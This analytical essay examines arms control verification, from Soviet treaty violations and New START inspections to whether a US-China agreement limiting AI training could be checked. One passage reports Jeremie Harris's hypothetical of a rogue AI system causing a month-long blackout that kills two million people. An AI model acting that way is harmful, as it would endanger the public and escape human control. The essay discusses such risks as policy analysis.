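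The Soviet Union never finished the radar or built the rest of the nationwide interceptor system that critics had feared it would direct. Citing Pentagon assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in 1988 Soviet missile defence programmes were about ten years behind similar American work, and that an attacker could overwhelm the 100 interceptors in the existing system. The violation brought Moscow almost no military benefit and years of diplomatic trouble. It also gave opponents of other treaties an argument. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), published within weeks of the discovery, used the radar as evidence against ratifying SALT II.

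### Agreements that largely held

The 1963 test ban had no inspectors but covered only tests that were hard to hide. Nobody has shown that the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain deliberately tested a weapon in the atmosphere, in space or under water after the treaty took effect. Some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids. The two governments complained about each other's leaks, but neither left the treaty over them.

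A more serious doubt arose on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash of light, of the kind produced by nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, over the ocean south of Africa. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help, though nobody has proved it. Both countries had joined the treaty. The ban's record is otherwise good, in large part because the main nuclear powers could still test weapons underground.

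The presidential nuclear initiatives had neither a treaty nor inspectors. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its ships. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons from service. The United States cared more about getting warheads out of the collapsing Soviet Union quickly than about counting every one. Negotiating inspections of warhead stores first would probably have taken years, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist within three months of Bush's speech.

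The lack of verification later led to a dispute over compliance. Since 2004 American officials have said that Russia did not fulfil all its pledges, especially on warheads for its ground forces. Russia answered that it had carried out the initiatives almost completely and described them as goodwill measures. The governments had never agreed how many weapons each started with, so outsiders cannot say how many are missing. Even if the American charge is true, Russia withdrew far more weapons than it is accused of keeping. It also had its own reason to withdraw them, since many were in republics that were breaking away.

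The Moscow Treaty has the cleanest record, but that record is little evidence of compliance. The treaty required the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by 31 December 2012. New START replaced it in February 2011, before the limit took effect, so neither side could have violated the limit. Even if the treaty had survived, it would have expired on the day the limit took effect, and it did not require either side to destroy any warheads.

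The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003, although it had no verification provisions of its own. Kyl, Lugar and Inhofe, who had criticised the verification of the test ban in 1999, were still senators, and none voted against it. They could point out that inspections under an older treaty, START I, would continue until 2009 and reveal much about Russian forces. But President George W. Bush had already announced the same American reductions in 2001, before there was a treaty. The test ban would have prohibited nuclear tests that its opponents wanted the United States to remain free to conduct, while the Moscow Treaty required no cuts that they opposed. The contrast supports Krass's view that arguments about verification are often really arguments about the limits themselves.

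### Why the record is misleading

Historians can count only the violations that someone discovered. A list drawn up in 1988 might have recorded the Soviet biological programme as a disputed accusation, since a prominent American scientist was defending the Soviet account of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. In SIPRI's 1985 study, Krass concluded that neither superpower could seek a significant military advantage without a high risk of discovery. That was a reasonable judgment about missiles, but the Soviet Union was then hiding a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

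Undetected violations make weak verification look better than it is. Suppose there are two groups of twenty agreements, and states violate six agreements in each group. If monitors discover 90 per cent of violations in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, they will find about five in the first and one in the second. The poorly monitored group will seem to have the better record, even though states violated the same number of agreements in both.

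A state may also comply for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Governments prefer to sign limits that match what they already plan to do, as the United States did in the Moscow Treaty. They are also more willing to leave out inspectors when violations would be visible from a distance or would bring little advantage. The 1963 ban and the Moscow Treaty may therefore have succeeded because of what they limited, so their success does not show that states would obey an unverified limit on something valuable and easy to hide.

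Lists of arms control failures can include ones that weak verification did not cause. In 1999, Spring used five arms control policies to illustrate his case against the test ban. One of them, a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons, never became an agreement, so nobody could violate it. Another was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. His main complaint was that other countries kept building cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but by his own account the treaty did not limit those ships. Better monitoring would not have fixed that gap in the treaty's coverage.

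An agreement's effect is best judged against what each state would have done without it, which can rarely be observed. Spring made this comparison in a footnote about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He cited evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty from the outset, but thought that without it the Soviets "would almost certainly have undertaken a more ambitious national missile defense program". If he was right, the treaty limited Soviet missile defense despite the violations.

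## What national intelligence sees with and without an agreement

A government watches a dangerous rival whether or not the two have signed a treaty, and its satellites, antennas and informants will miss some weapons either way. A critic who objects that a treaty would leave violations undetected therefore also has to show that the government would be safer with imperfect intelligence and no treaty. In the footnote on missile defence, Spring considered what the Soviet Union would have built without a treaty. The equivalent question for intelligence is what the United States would have seen without one.

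In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006) proposed judging an imperfect verification system by whether it weakens or strengthens national security, a test close to Specter's question in the 1999 debate. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, doubted that a government could safely rely on intelligence alone. When the United States sought support for invading Iraq, it wrongly told the UN Security Council that trucks in satellite images were mobile weapons laboratories. Chayes judges that the UN inspectors in Iraq were more correct than American intelligence. However, those inspectors had special powers, and Iraq had evaded ordinary nuclear inspections before 1991. Her examples better support using inspectors and intelligence together than trusting either alone.

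### What an agreement adds and what it takes away

An agreement can give analysts a declared number to check. An analyst who sees twelve missiles at a base in a satellite photograph can tell little about compliance without knowing how many should be there. Ifft notes that without an agreed starting count it could be very difficult to establish later quantities. Under the 2010 New START treaty, every long-range missile and heavy bomber also carried its own identifying number, which inspectors could read. A missile missing from the declarations would be illegal even if the total stayed within the limit. But declarations do not reveal what a state has left out; a dissident group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

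Some agreements also protect the satellites. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), Soviet spokesmen still called it unlawful to collect intelligence by satellite in 1960, but the missile agreements of 1972 forbade interference with the satellites. The agreements also banned concealment but exempted existing construction and maintenance practices, and American officials later complained that Moscow exploited the exemption. But without the agreements, Moscow could have hidden whatever it liked without breaking any promise to Washington.

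A violated promise also gives a government grounds for complaint. Vaynman, who has also advised the State Department, makes this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), saying that under a formal agreement both sides understand that cheating matters. But the promise has to be clear and mutual. Perry quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger conceding in the 1970s that the most Washington could allege about some Soviet missiles was a "violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement".

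Even a clear violation may be awkward to expose. Perry observed that to stop it, the United States would have to disclose what it knew, which might reveal how it found out. Inspectors help because both sides already know how the inspectors got their evidence.

But an agreement may also make a government complacent, a risk DeSutter warned of when inspections find nothing. It may slow the government's response too, because a state that has closed production lines needs time to reopen them, and Perry thought a democracy would struggle to fund a rapid build-up on ambiguous evidence.

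Dodge and Hochberg expect only the law-abiding side to comply, and point out that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home. They also claim that past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a cheater went on learning. This disadvantage is real if the cheating stays hidden, but once a violation is known, the complying side has more legal options than they suggest. When Russia stopped supplying data under New START, the United States withheld its own and called this a lawful countermeasure.

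### New START before and after the inspections stopped

New START is unusually good evidence because the same two governments went from regular inspections to satellites alone in less than six years. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Governments can use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the treaty filled this gap. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number on missiles at each base. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and the inspectors then checked the number on one missile they picked. Each side also notified the other when a missile entered or left deployment, for example because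 its submarine went in for long repairs.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides made all 18 in 2011 and that the data exchanges were giving "a very detailed picture" of both forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. If that count runs to early 2020, it averages about six notifications a day and 36 inspections a year, the maximum for the two sides together.

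The inspectors saw very few warheads directly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate that Russia has about 330 land-based and 192 submarine-launched missiles, so ten checks a year would cover about 2 per cent of them. If Russia had misreported the load on one missile in a hundred, ten random checks would have had about a 10 per cent chance of finding a false figure. If it had misreported one in ten, the chance would have been 65 per cent. Inspections could therefore easily miss a handful of extra warheads, but they made it hard to add hundreds undetected. They mattered mainly because they made it risky to lie in the declarations.

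This system broke down in stages. The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia barred their return in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to respect its limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

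| Period | What Russia provided under the treaty | What Washington concluded about the warhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to March 2020 | Inspections, data and notifications | Russia in compliance (2012 finding) |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Data and notifications | Probably under the limit at the end of 2022, but unable to confirm compliance all year |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | A promise to keep the limits | No large excess in 2024; possibly a small one |
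| Since February 2026 | Nothing | No limit left to judge |

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia reported 1,549 warheads in its last declaration, in September 2022, which was one fewer than the treaty allowed. Russia was so close to the limit that even a small error in an American estimate could hide a violation. For 2024, the U.S. State Department could say with high confidence only that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

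The State Department judged that none of this threatened US national security. It had reached a similar judgment in January 2023, when it said any excess in earlier months had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The loss of inspections and data therefore made US estimates less precise, but the United States could still notice a large build-up. By 2024 the treaty had failed an airtight standard, because nobody could rule out a few extra warheads, but it still met Nitze's standard. The State Department added that inspections and data would have been "uniquely valuable", though they would not have removed all uncertainty.

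The period from 2023 to 2026 shows how well intelligence works for a few years after the data stop, but not how well it would have worked if there had never been a treaty. American analysts were still working from twelve years of declarations, and Russia had promised to keep the limits, so the period does not prove, as critics of inspection might claim, that intelligence alone is enough. Knowledge from declarations also goes out of date. The State Department warned in its report on 2023, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, that American confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia kept withholding information.

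Weapons that no treaty ever covered come closer to showing what national intelligence can see without an agreement. Under treaty, Russia declared the exact number of its deployed strategic warheads. For its shorter-range nuclear weapons, the Congressional Research Service can report only a US Strategic Command estimate of up to 2,000.

### After the treaty expired

Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects the loss to affect budgets. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that as confidence falls, a narrow estimate of Russian forces will become a wide range, and commanders who must plan for the top of it will "probably ask for more stuff". The analyst Matt Korda also expects more worst-case planning, according to Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026). Better information can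 therefore save money even when the rival is complying.

The uncertainty could grow quickly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Russia could in theory load hundreds of extra warheads onto missiles and bombers it has already deployed, and these would be hard to count by satellite. The ban on interfering with satellites has also ended, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that if an early-warning satellite stopped working, analysts could suspect that an attack was under way. Older agreements still provide some openness. In 2023, the United States was still notifying Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 one (U.S. State Department, 2023).

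In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Later in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who had given details of the alleged Chinese test, said in Washington that he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, according to RFE/RL. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that by August the two governments were holding no talks on the subject.

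American intelligence would have had the same satellites with or without Russia's promise to observe limits, and the promise might have held down the number of warheads they had to look for. The objection some experts made to the Council on Foreign Relations, that limits without verification would be useless, is therefore weak. A better objection is that the limits would have restricted America's freedom to respond, which perfect detection of Russian warheads would not have changed. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, wants a modest increase in American warheads because China's growing force presents more targets, and the old limits would have restricted that increase. DiNanno, of the State Department, likewise said that extending the treaty would not have been beneficial because it left out China and Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

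### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these gains and risks trade off. Suppose that without a treaty the rival builds a weapon with probability 0.8, and that intelligence misses 40 per cent of such programmes. A missed programme costs 3, in arbitrary units of harm. The expected loss is then

0.8 × 0.40 × 3 = 0.96.

With a treaty, declarations and inspections reduce the share of missed programmes to 30 per cent. But each missed programme now costs 10, because the government has held back its own weapons and is less prepared. If the rival cheats with probability *p*, the expected loss is

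*p* × 0.30 × 10 = 3*p*.

The treaty is better when 3*p* is less than 0.96, so when the probability of cheating is below 0.32. If the government puts that probability at 0.20, signing cuts its expected loss from 0.96 to 0.60, even though three in ten violations would go undetected.

All these numbers are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Treaty is better if the chance of cheating is below |
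|---|---|
| Original example | 0.32 |
| The treaty adds no information, so intelligence still misses 40% | 0.24 |
| Complacency raises the share missed under the treaty to 50% | 0.19 |
| The government keeps weapons research in reserve, so a missed violation costs 5 | 0.64 |
| Without a treaty the rival hides less, so intelligence misses only 20% | 0.16 |

In the second row, the government learns nothing new from the treaty, but signing still makes sense if cheating is unlikely enough, because the treaty makes the rival less likely to build. The largest improvement comes from being prepared to restart the government's own programme quickly, rather than from better detection. A missed violation is then less dangerous, so the government can reasonably sign with a less trustworthy rival.

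The last row supports the critics. A state with no treaty to break has less reason to hide what it is building, so intelligence may work better without an agreement. Bans on concealment counter this effect, but a state that is already cheating may ignore them too.

The calculation also leaves out the programmes that intelligence detects, which still cause some loss because the government has to respond to them. If the loss from a detected programme is 1 without a treaty and 2 with one, the expected losses become 1.44 and 4.4*p*, and the threshold barely moves, to 0.33. Not having to build the weapons also saves the government money. If that saving is worth 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.44.

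A comparison of averages may not persuade a cautious government. With a 0.20 chance of cheating, the treaty cuts the probability of a missed programme from 32 per cent to 6 per cent, but raises the harm if one is missed from 3 to 10. An official who thought a loss of 10 might be fatal to the country could reasonably refuse the treaty. Since his objection would be to the size of the worst loss, he should look for ways to reduce that loss as well as for better sensors.

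The probability of cheating, *p*, depends on how well the treaty detects violations as well as on the rival. In the example, the treaty detects 70 per cent of violations. By the deterrence condition, that deters any state whose gain from undetected cheating is less than about 2.3 times its loss if caught. Estimating *p* means judging how likely the rival's gain is to exceed that threshold, and the estimate should fall as detection improves.

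### Chinese AI computing without a treaty

The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI chips, so any agreement can be judged against what Washington can already learn about Chinese computing. The public evidence includes prosecutions, company records and documents that Chinese buyers published themselves. Dodge and Hochberg give several examples in a section of their article that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. An earlier Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services.

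Detecting smuggled servers and detecting remote rentals call for different kinds of intelligence. Smuggled servers leave a trail of orders, shipments and false paperwork. Because American companies sell many of the parts, investigators can start from the seller's records, which analysts counting Soviet missiles could not do. When a Chinese company rents chips over the internet, the hardware may never enter China. Even a perfect count of the chips in China would then understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use.

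Neither case shows how many other chips took the same route. A prosecution reveals one diversion. To estimate the total, analysts would need figures for sales and the legal stock, and some measure of how much smuggling investigators miss. American agencies may hold secret evidence on all of these, but secrecy would limit how they could use it in public.

Outsiders can also learn from what Chinese developers release. DeepSeek's R1, a model published in January 2025, reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Analysts can't tell from that figure which chips DeepSeek used or what it spent on earlier experiments. An agreement that required developers to declare large training runs would give analysts a specific claim to compare with power use, chip purchases and the finished model. Without such an agreement, a Chinese company that obtains restricted chips may break American export law, but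 China has not broken a promise to the United States.

In the worked comparison, China's behaviour without a treaty is easier to predict than Russia's, because both countries are already building AI as fast as they can. If the chance that the rival builds rises from 0.8 to 1 and the other figures stay the same, the treaty is better when the chance of cheating is below 0.40. But if the loss from a missed programme were 20 under an AI agreement, because the complying side had given up a decisive lead, the threshold would fall to 0.20. The result depends at least as much on what a hidden programme could achieve as on how well inspectors could find it.

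Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should reject AI arms control and instead deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. They cite estimates that the US advantage could last five to ten years. They also treat the smuggling and cloud cases as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, but those cases are failures of the export controls they would rely on. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where the chips go, just as it would to verify a limit on them. If it cannot track them well enough for a treaty, chips will get past its export controls too, and without a treaty it would have no Chinese declarations to check.

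## The claim that AI pauses and treaties cannot be verified, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors, but it did not explain how anyone would check. It appealed mainly to companies, and asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly, but the companies went on training.

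Later proposals asked states to make binding promises to each other, so their drafters had to plan for cheating from the start. In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from advanced AI, drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted dangerous research and the scale of AI training, but people could keep using existing applications. Verification was central to the draft because the parties would not trust one another.

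By 2026 some proposals asked for a slower pace instead of a halt. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, appeared that July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The same day, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi would not be hard: "This is like a one-page document." A document that short would leave little room to explain how each side would check the other's compliance.

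Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." That is an objection to any limit, even one that could be verified perfectly. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that his top officials did doubt whether any agreement could be credibly enforced or verified, and that the administration was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all.

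### Five claims in one objection

People who call an AI agreement unverifiable may mean several different things. Dodge and Hochberg combine most of these meanings in their paper, which first appeared on 13 July 2026 and makes the fullest case against AI arms control.

| Claim | What it would take to answer it |
|---|---|
| Monitors cannot see prohibited AI work | Better detection |
| AI has too many uses for anyone to define a violation | A limit that applies whatever the AI is for |
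| China would cheat while the law held Americans to the treaty | Better detection, and an American right to stop complying |
| Nobody would punish a violation | A response that the violator expects and fears |
| The technology for verification is not ready | Development and testing before the limit takes effect |

On detection, Dodge and Hochberg write that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible". They do not elaborate, but presumably mean that developers will not let inspectors examine a model they want to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem for weapons. Inspections that revealed less would ease it.

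The part of the article that Claude largely wrote goes further. It describes the competition as one over chip time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and concludes that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". But although a developer can copy weights onto a drive and no treaty could cap talent, chips and power plants are physical objects that somebody has to buy and house. An agreement also doesn't have to limit everything that goes into a weapon. The missile agreements of the 1970s capped launchers but did not limit rocket engineers. Engineers have proposed ways to check AI limits that range from counting chips to inspecting whole laboratories, and whether this version of the objection holds depends on how well such methods work.

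The argument about dual use is a serious objection to a ban on particular uses, such as military planning, but matters much less for a limit on the scale of training. The article points out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins with "no inspectable change in inventory". An inspector looking at the computers would therefore see nothing different if a developer began a banned use. A training run above the limit, however, breaks the rule whatever the developer wants the model for.

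However, a limit on scale restricts harmless work along with dangerous work, and it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. Governments would have to keep revising it, and each revision could start a new dispute. Better sensors would not settle these disputes, just as they could not have settled whether the test ban treaty covered hydronuclear tests. The two governments may also mean different things by the same words. Jay Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

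### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing favours an AI treaty partly because it intends to cheat while courts in the United States enforce the limits there. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from a treaty that slowed everyone else while China sped up. As evidence, they cite China's record in trade agreements, where they say it accepts the benefits and uses state power to avoid enforcement.

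Kimmel, a former American diplomat who favours talks, gives another example. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for their own companies by hacking. The promise was short-lived, and nobody could enforce it. It depended on the intention behind a theft, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. The case is good evidence that a vague promise will not restrain China, but weaker evidence that a limit on something measurable would fail.

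Better detection would partly answer the worry about unequal compliance. If the United States could see that China was breaking the agreement, it could stop complying itself, as it did when Russia withheld data under New START. The danger is that a violation could go undetected long enough to give China a lasting lead. How serious this is depends on what a hidden programme could achieve.

But if Dodge and Hochberg are right that Beijing wants a treaty only because it expects to cheat, detection good enough to prevent cheating would remove China's reason to sign. A verifiable treaty would then fail just as surely as an unverifiable one, although for a different reason. Dodge and Hochberg make much the same point when they write that China will take part only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage.

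### Whether anyone would respond

Dodge and Hochberg's historical section relies mainly on enforcement failures, such as Versailles, which better detection would not have prevented. The article also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that meaningful limits between strategic adversaries are politically impossible. If Gray was right, the quality of verification hardly matters. The INF Treaty counts against his thesis, because two adversaries destroyed a whole class of missiles under inspection. A defender of Gray could reply that the Soviet Union under Gorbachev was ceasing to be an adversary.

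Other writers think a deal could include its own means of enforcement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes", which she thinks would not require trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. A threat that can bring a state into an agreement might also keep it there, if Washington were still willing to carry it out.

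Dodge and Hochberg also fear that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would spread AI the way "Atoms for Peace" spread nuclear knowledge. President Eisenhower proposed that programme in 1953. It gave countries nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of the knowledge ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg may be right about that organisation, but their warning concerns technology sharing rather than verification, and a limit on AI training does not require anyone to hand over a model.

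### What negotiators expect

Of the five complaints, only the one that verification technology is not ready could be resolved by time without any change in the politics. Jeremie and Edouard Harris made it after interviewing people who had negotiated arms control agreements. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which in March 2024 published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Their post *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty* is based on those interviews. The podcast host Liron Shapira called the interviewees "the top arms control negotiators" and summarised the brothers' conclusion as a forecast that no treaty will happen if things continue as they are.

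Jeremie Harris told him that a treaty was "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Better detection would not remove that objection, since senators can block a treaty for any reason, as they did in 1999. But Harris also described an emergency in which leaders would not wait for the Senate. He expects a rogue AI system to cause a deadly accident, such as a power cut that leaves 93 million Americans without electricity for a month and kills two million people. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and have to make sure that China had stopped too. Harris said that "today we do not have the verification technology" to do that with confidence.

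An agreement between two presidents can do much of what a treaty does without needing 67 Senate votes, as the nuclear initiatives of 1991 showed. Interviews like the brothers' can show how experienced people reason, but not how common a view is among negotiators. A career in nuclear talks also gives someone more authority on the Senate than on whether monitors could track AI chips.

Kimmel polled experts more systematically. One group had taken part in official talks between the United States and China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was working on AI safety in unofficial dialogues between the two countries. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress and on the topic's importance in reducing serious risks. The veterans of official talks gave only two topics a better than 50 per cent chance: nuclear risk,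 on which the governments had already reached some agreement, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. Both groups mostly agreed that cooperation would be valuable.

The question covered every way in which talks can fail, so the low scores do not measure doubts about verification alone. Kimmel's examples of failure mostly have other causes. China suspended climate and military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

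### Beijing's suspicion of containment

Chinese officials have distrusted American proposals to limit AI since the first official talks. Presidents Xi and Biden discussed an emergency channel for AI at Woodside, California, in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in 2024. The Los Angeles Times interviewed four people who attended for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and reported that the Chinese side dismissed the risk of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

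Most accounts of the Geneva meeting come from Americans. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took its task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans also complained that China had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not engage with the technical risks. It adds that a few months later the United States did not invite China to a meeting of national AI safety institutes it held in San Francisco. An invitation might have brought in the technical counterparts those Americans had found missing in Geneva.

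The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was still warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The US government had already used national security to justify its blacklists and export controls.

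Chinese state media called Amodei's proposed slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI development, according to the Hindustan Times. The accusation was easier to make because Amodei also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres or copying the abilities of American models. In May his company, Anthropic, had argued that democracies must lead in AI and should "decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and also want China to stay behind, but a Chinese official has little reason to treat the two requests separately.

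Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would favour China, while commentators in China think a slowdown would favour the United States. Who is right depends heavily on the terms. An estimate in the Hindustan Times puts China's computing power at about a seventh of America's. If both countries froze their computing at current levels, the gap would last as long as the treaty did. But if the United States had 70 units of computing and China had 10, a common ceiling of 30 would make the United States give up more than half of its computing and allow China to triple its own. China would not have to cheat to gain from that treaty.

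Better verification would not settle that dispute and could make part of it worse. Americans would have less reason to fear a secret Chinese programme, but China would lose any hope of catching up during a freeze. Salib expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second. Kimmel sees a precedent in nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

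Inspection can also be used to gather intelligence, a problem that Iraq and the Soviet Union faced. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials favoured the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is a sensible one to make to a sceptical Congress, but it confirms Beijing's suspicion that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence. Inspections inside data centres would reveal far more than diplomatic talks.

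Even so, Chinese experts do not necessarily dismiss the risks. A foreign author interviewed by The Wire China spent eight days visiting Chinese research institutes and companies, and was surprised that people brought up AI safety before he did, because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect otherwise. The research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies have moved more slowly, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results with a release in the past year.

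### What the two governments agreed without verification

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise, because that would mean examining the software in the other's most secret military system. They could agree anyway because neither gains much by cheating. A leader who handed the decision to a machine would mainly endanger his own control over his forces. The promise is narrow, since it leaves both sides free to use AI to analyse warnings of an attack. Sullivan valued it chiefly as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI.

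The talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive them. Xi's visit to Washington on 24 and 25 September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House announced two smaller steps, quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents.

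The channel does not restrict what either government does, so there is very little to verify. A government that calls and gets no answer knows immediately. The unanswered call of 2023 shows that this can happen, and that a working telephone line does not help if the other government doesn't want to talk.

After the September summit, Trump announced further meetings with Xi in China in November and at the G20 summit in Miami in December. He had also asked Xi for three-way nuclear arms control talks with Russia. On 16 November, a few days before Trump was due to meet both Xi and Vladimir Putin, *Don't Hold Your Breath* (Wolfsthal, 2026) put the odds of a firm or lasting nuclear agreement among them at "close to zero". On AI, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a process lasting at least one to two years that will not produce a single arms control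 treaty.

### Lack of verification or lack of will

The record up to late 2026 suggests that a lack of political will has been the main obstacle. The Geneva talks ran into trouble over export controls before they reached the subject of inspections. In September 2026, after many delays, officials added AI to a meeting about trade. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had a draft test ban and were haggling over a few inspections a year, whereas public accounts of the American and Chinese talks describe no proposed limit on AI development that an inspector could have checked. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blames both governments and the industry, which he says "chose ceremony over action" at the summit.

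Neither government has built the domestic institutions that a serious limit would need. An executive order in June 2026 began an American process for evaluating advanced models, which the Asia Society's study describes as voluntary, contested and incomplete. In China, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, but no body clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks. Both governments could fix this without trusting each other, though, as in RAND's model, each may hesitate because it doubts that the other will do the same.

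Some American opponents would not welcome better verification because they object to measurable commitments themselves. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms, but warns that finance ministry officials might negotiate binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" and says the discussions must avoid these at all costs.

Still, governments may lack the will partly because they expect verification to fail. Trump has said he fears that regulation would cede ground to China, and he might fear this less if he could see that China was also slowing down. Officials who think Beijing would cheat undetected have little reason to design a limit. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now and proposes that both countries improve AI safety in parallel, each on its own. This work could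 begin without inspectors, but neither country would know how much the other had done.

So far, it is hard to argue that solving the detection problem alone would have produced a treaty between 2023 and 2026, because Washington wanted to keep its lead and Beijing did not want to make that lead permanent. A clear test of whether verification was the obstacle would come if one government offered a specific limit and the other said it would accept that limit with adequate inspection.

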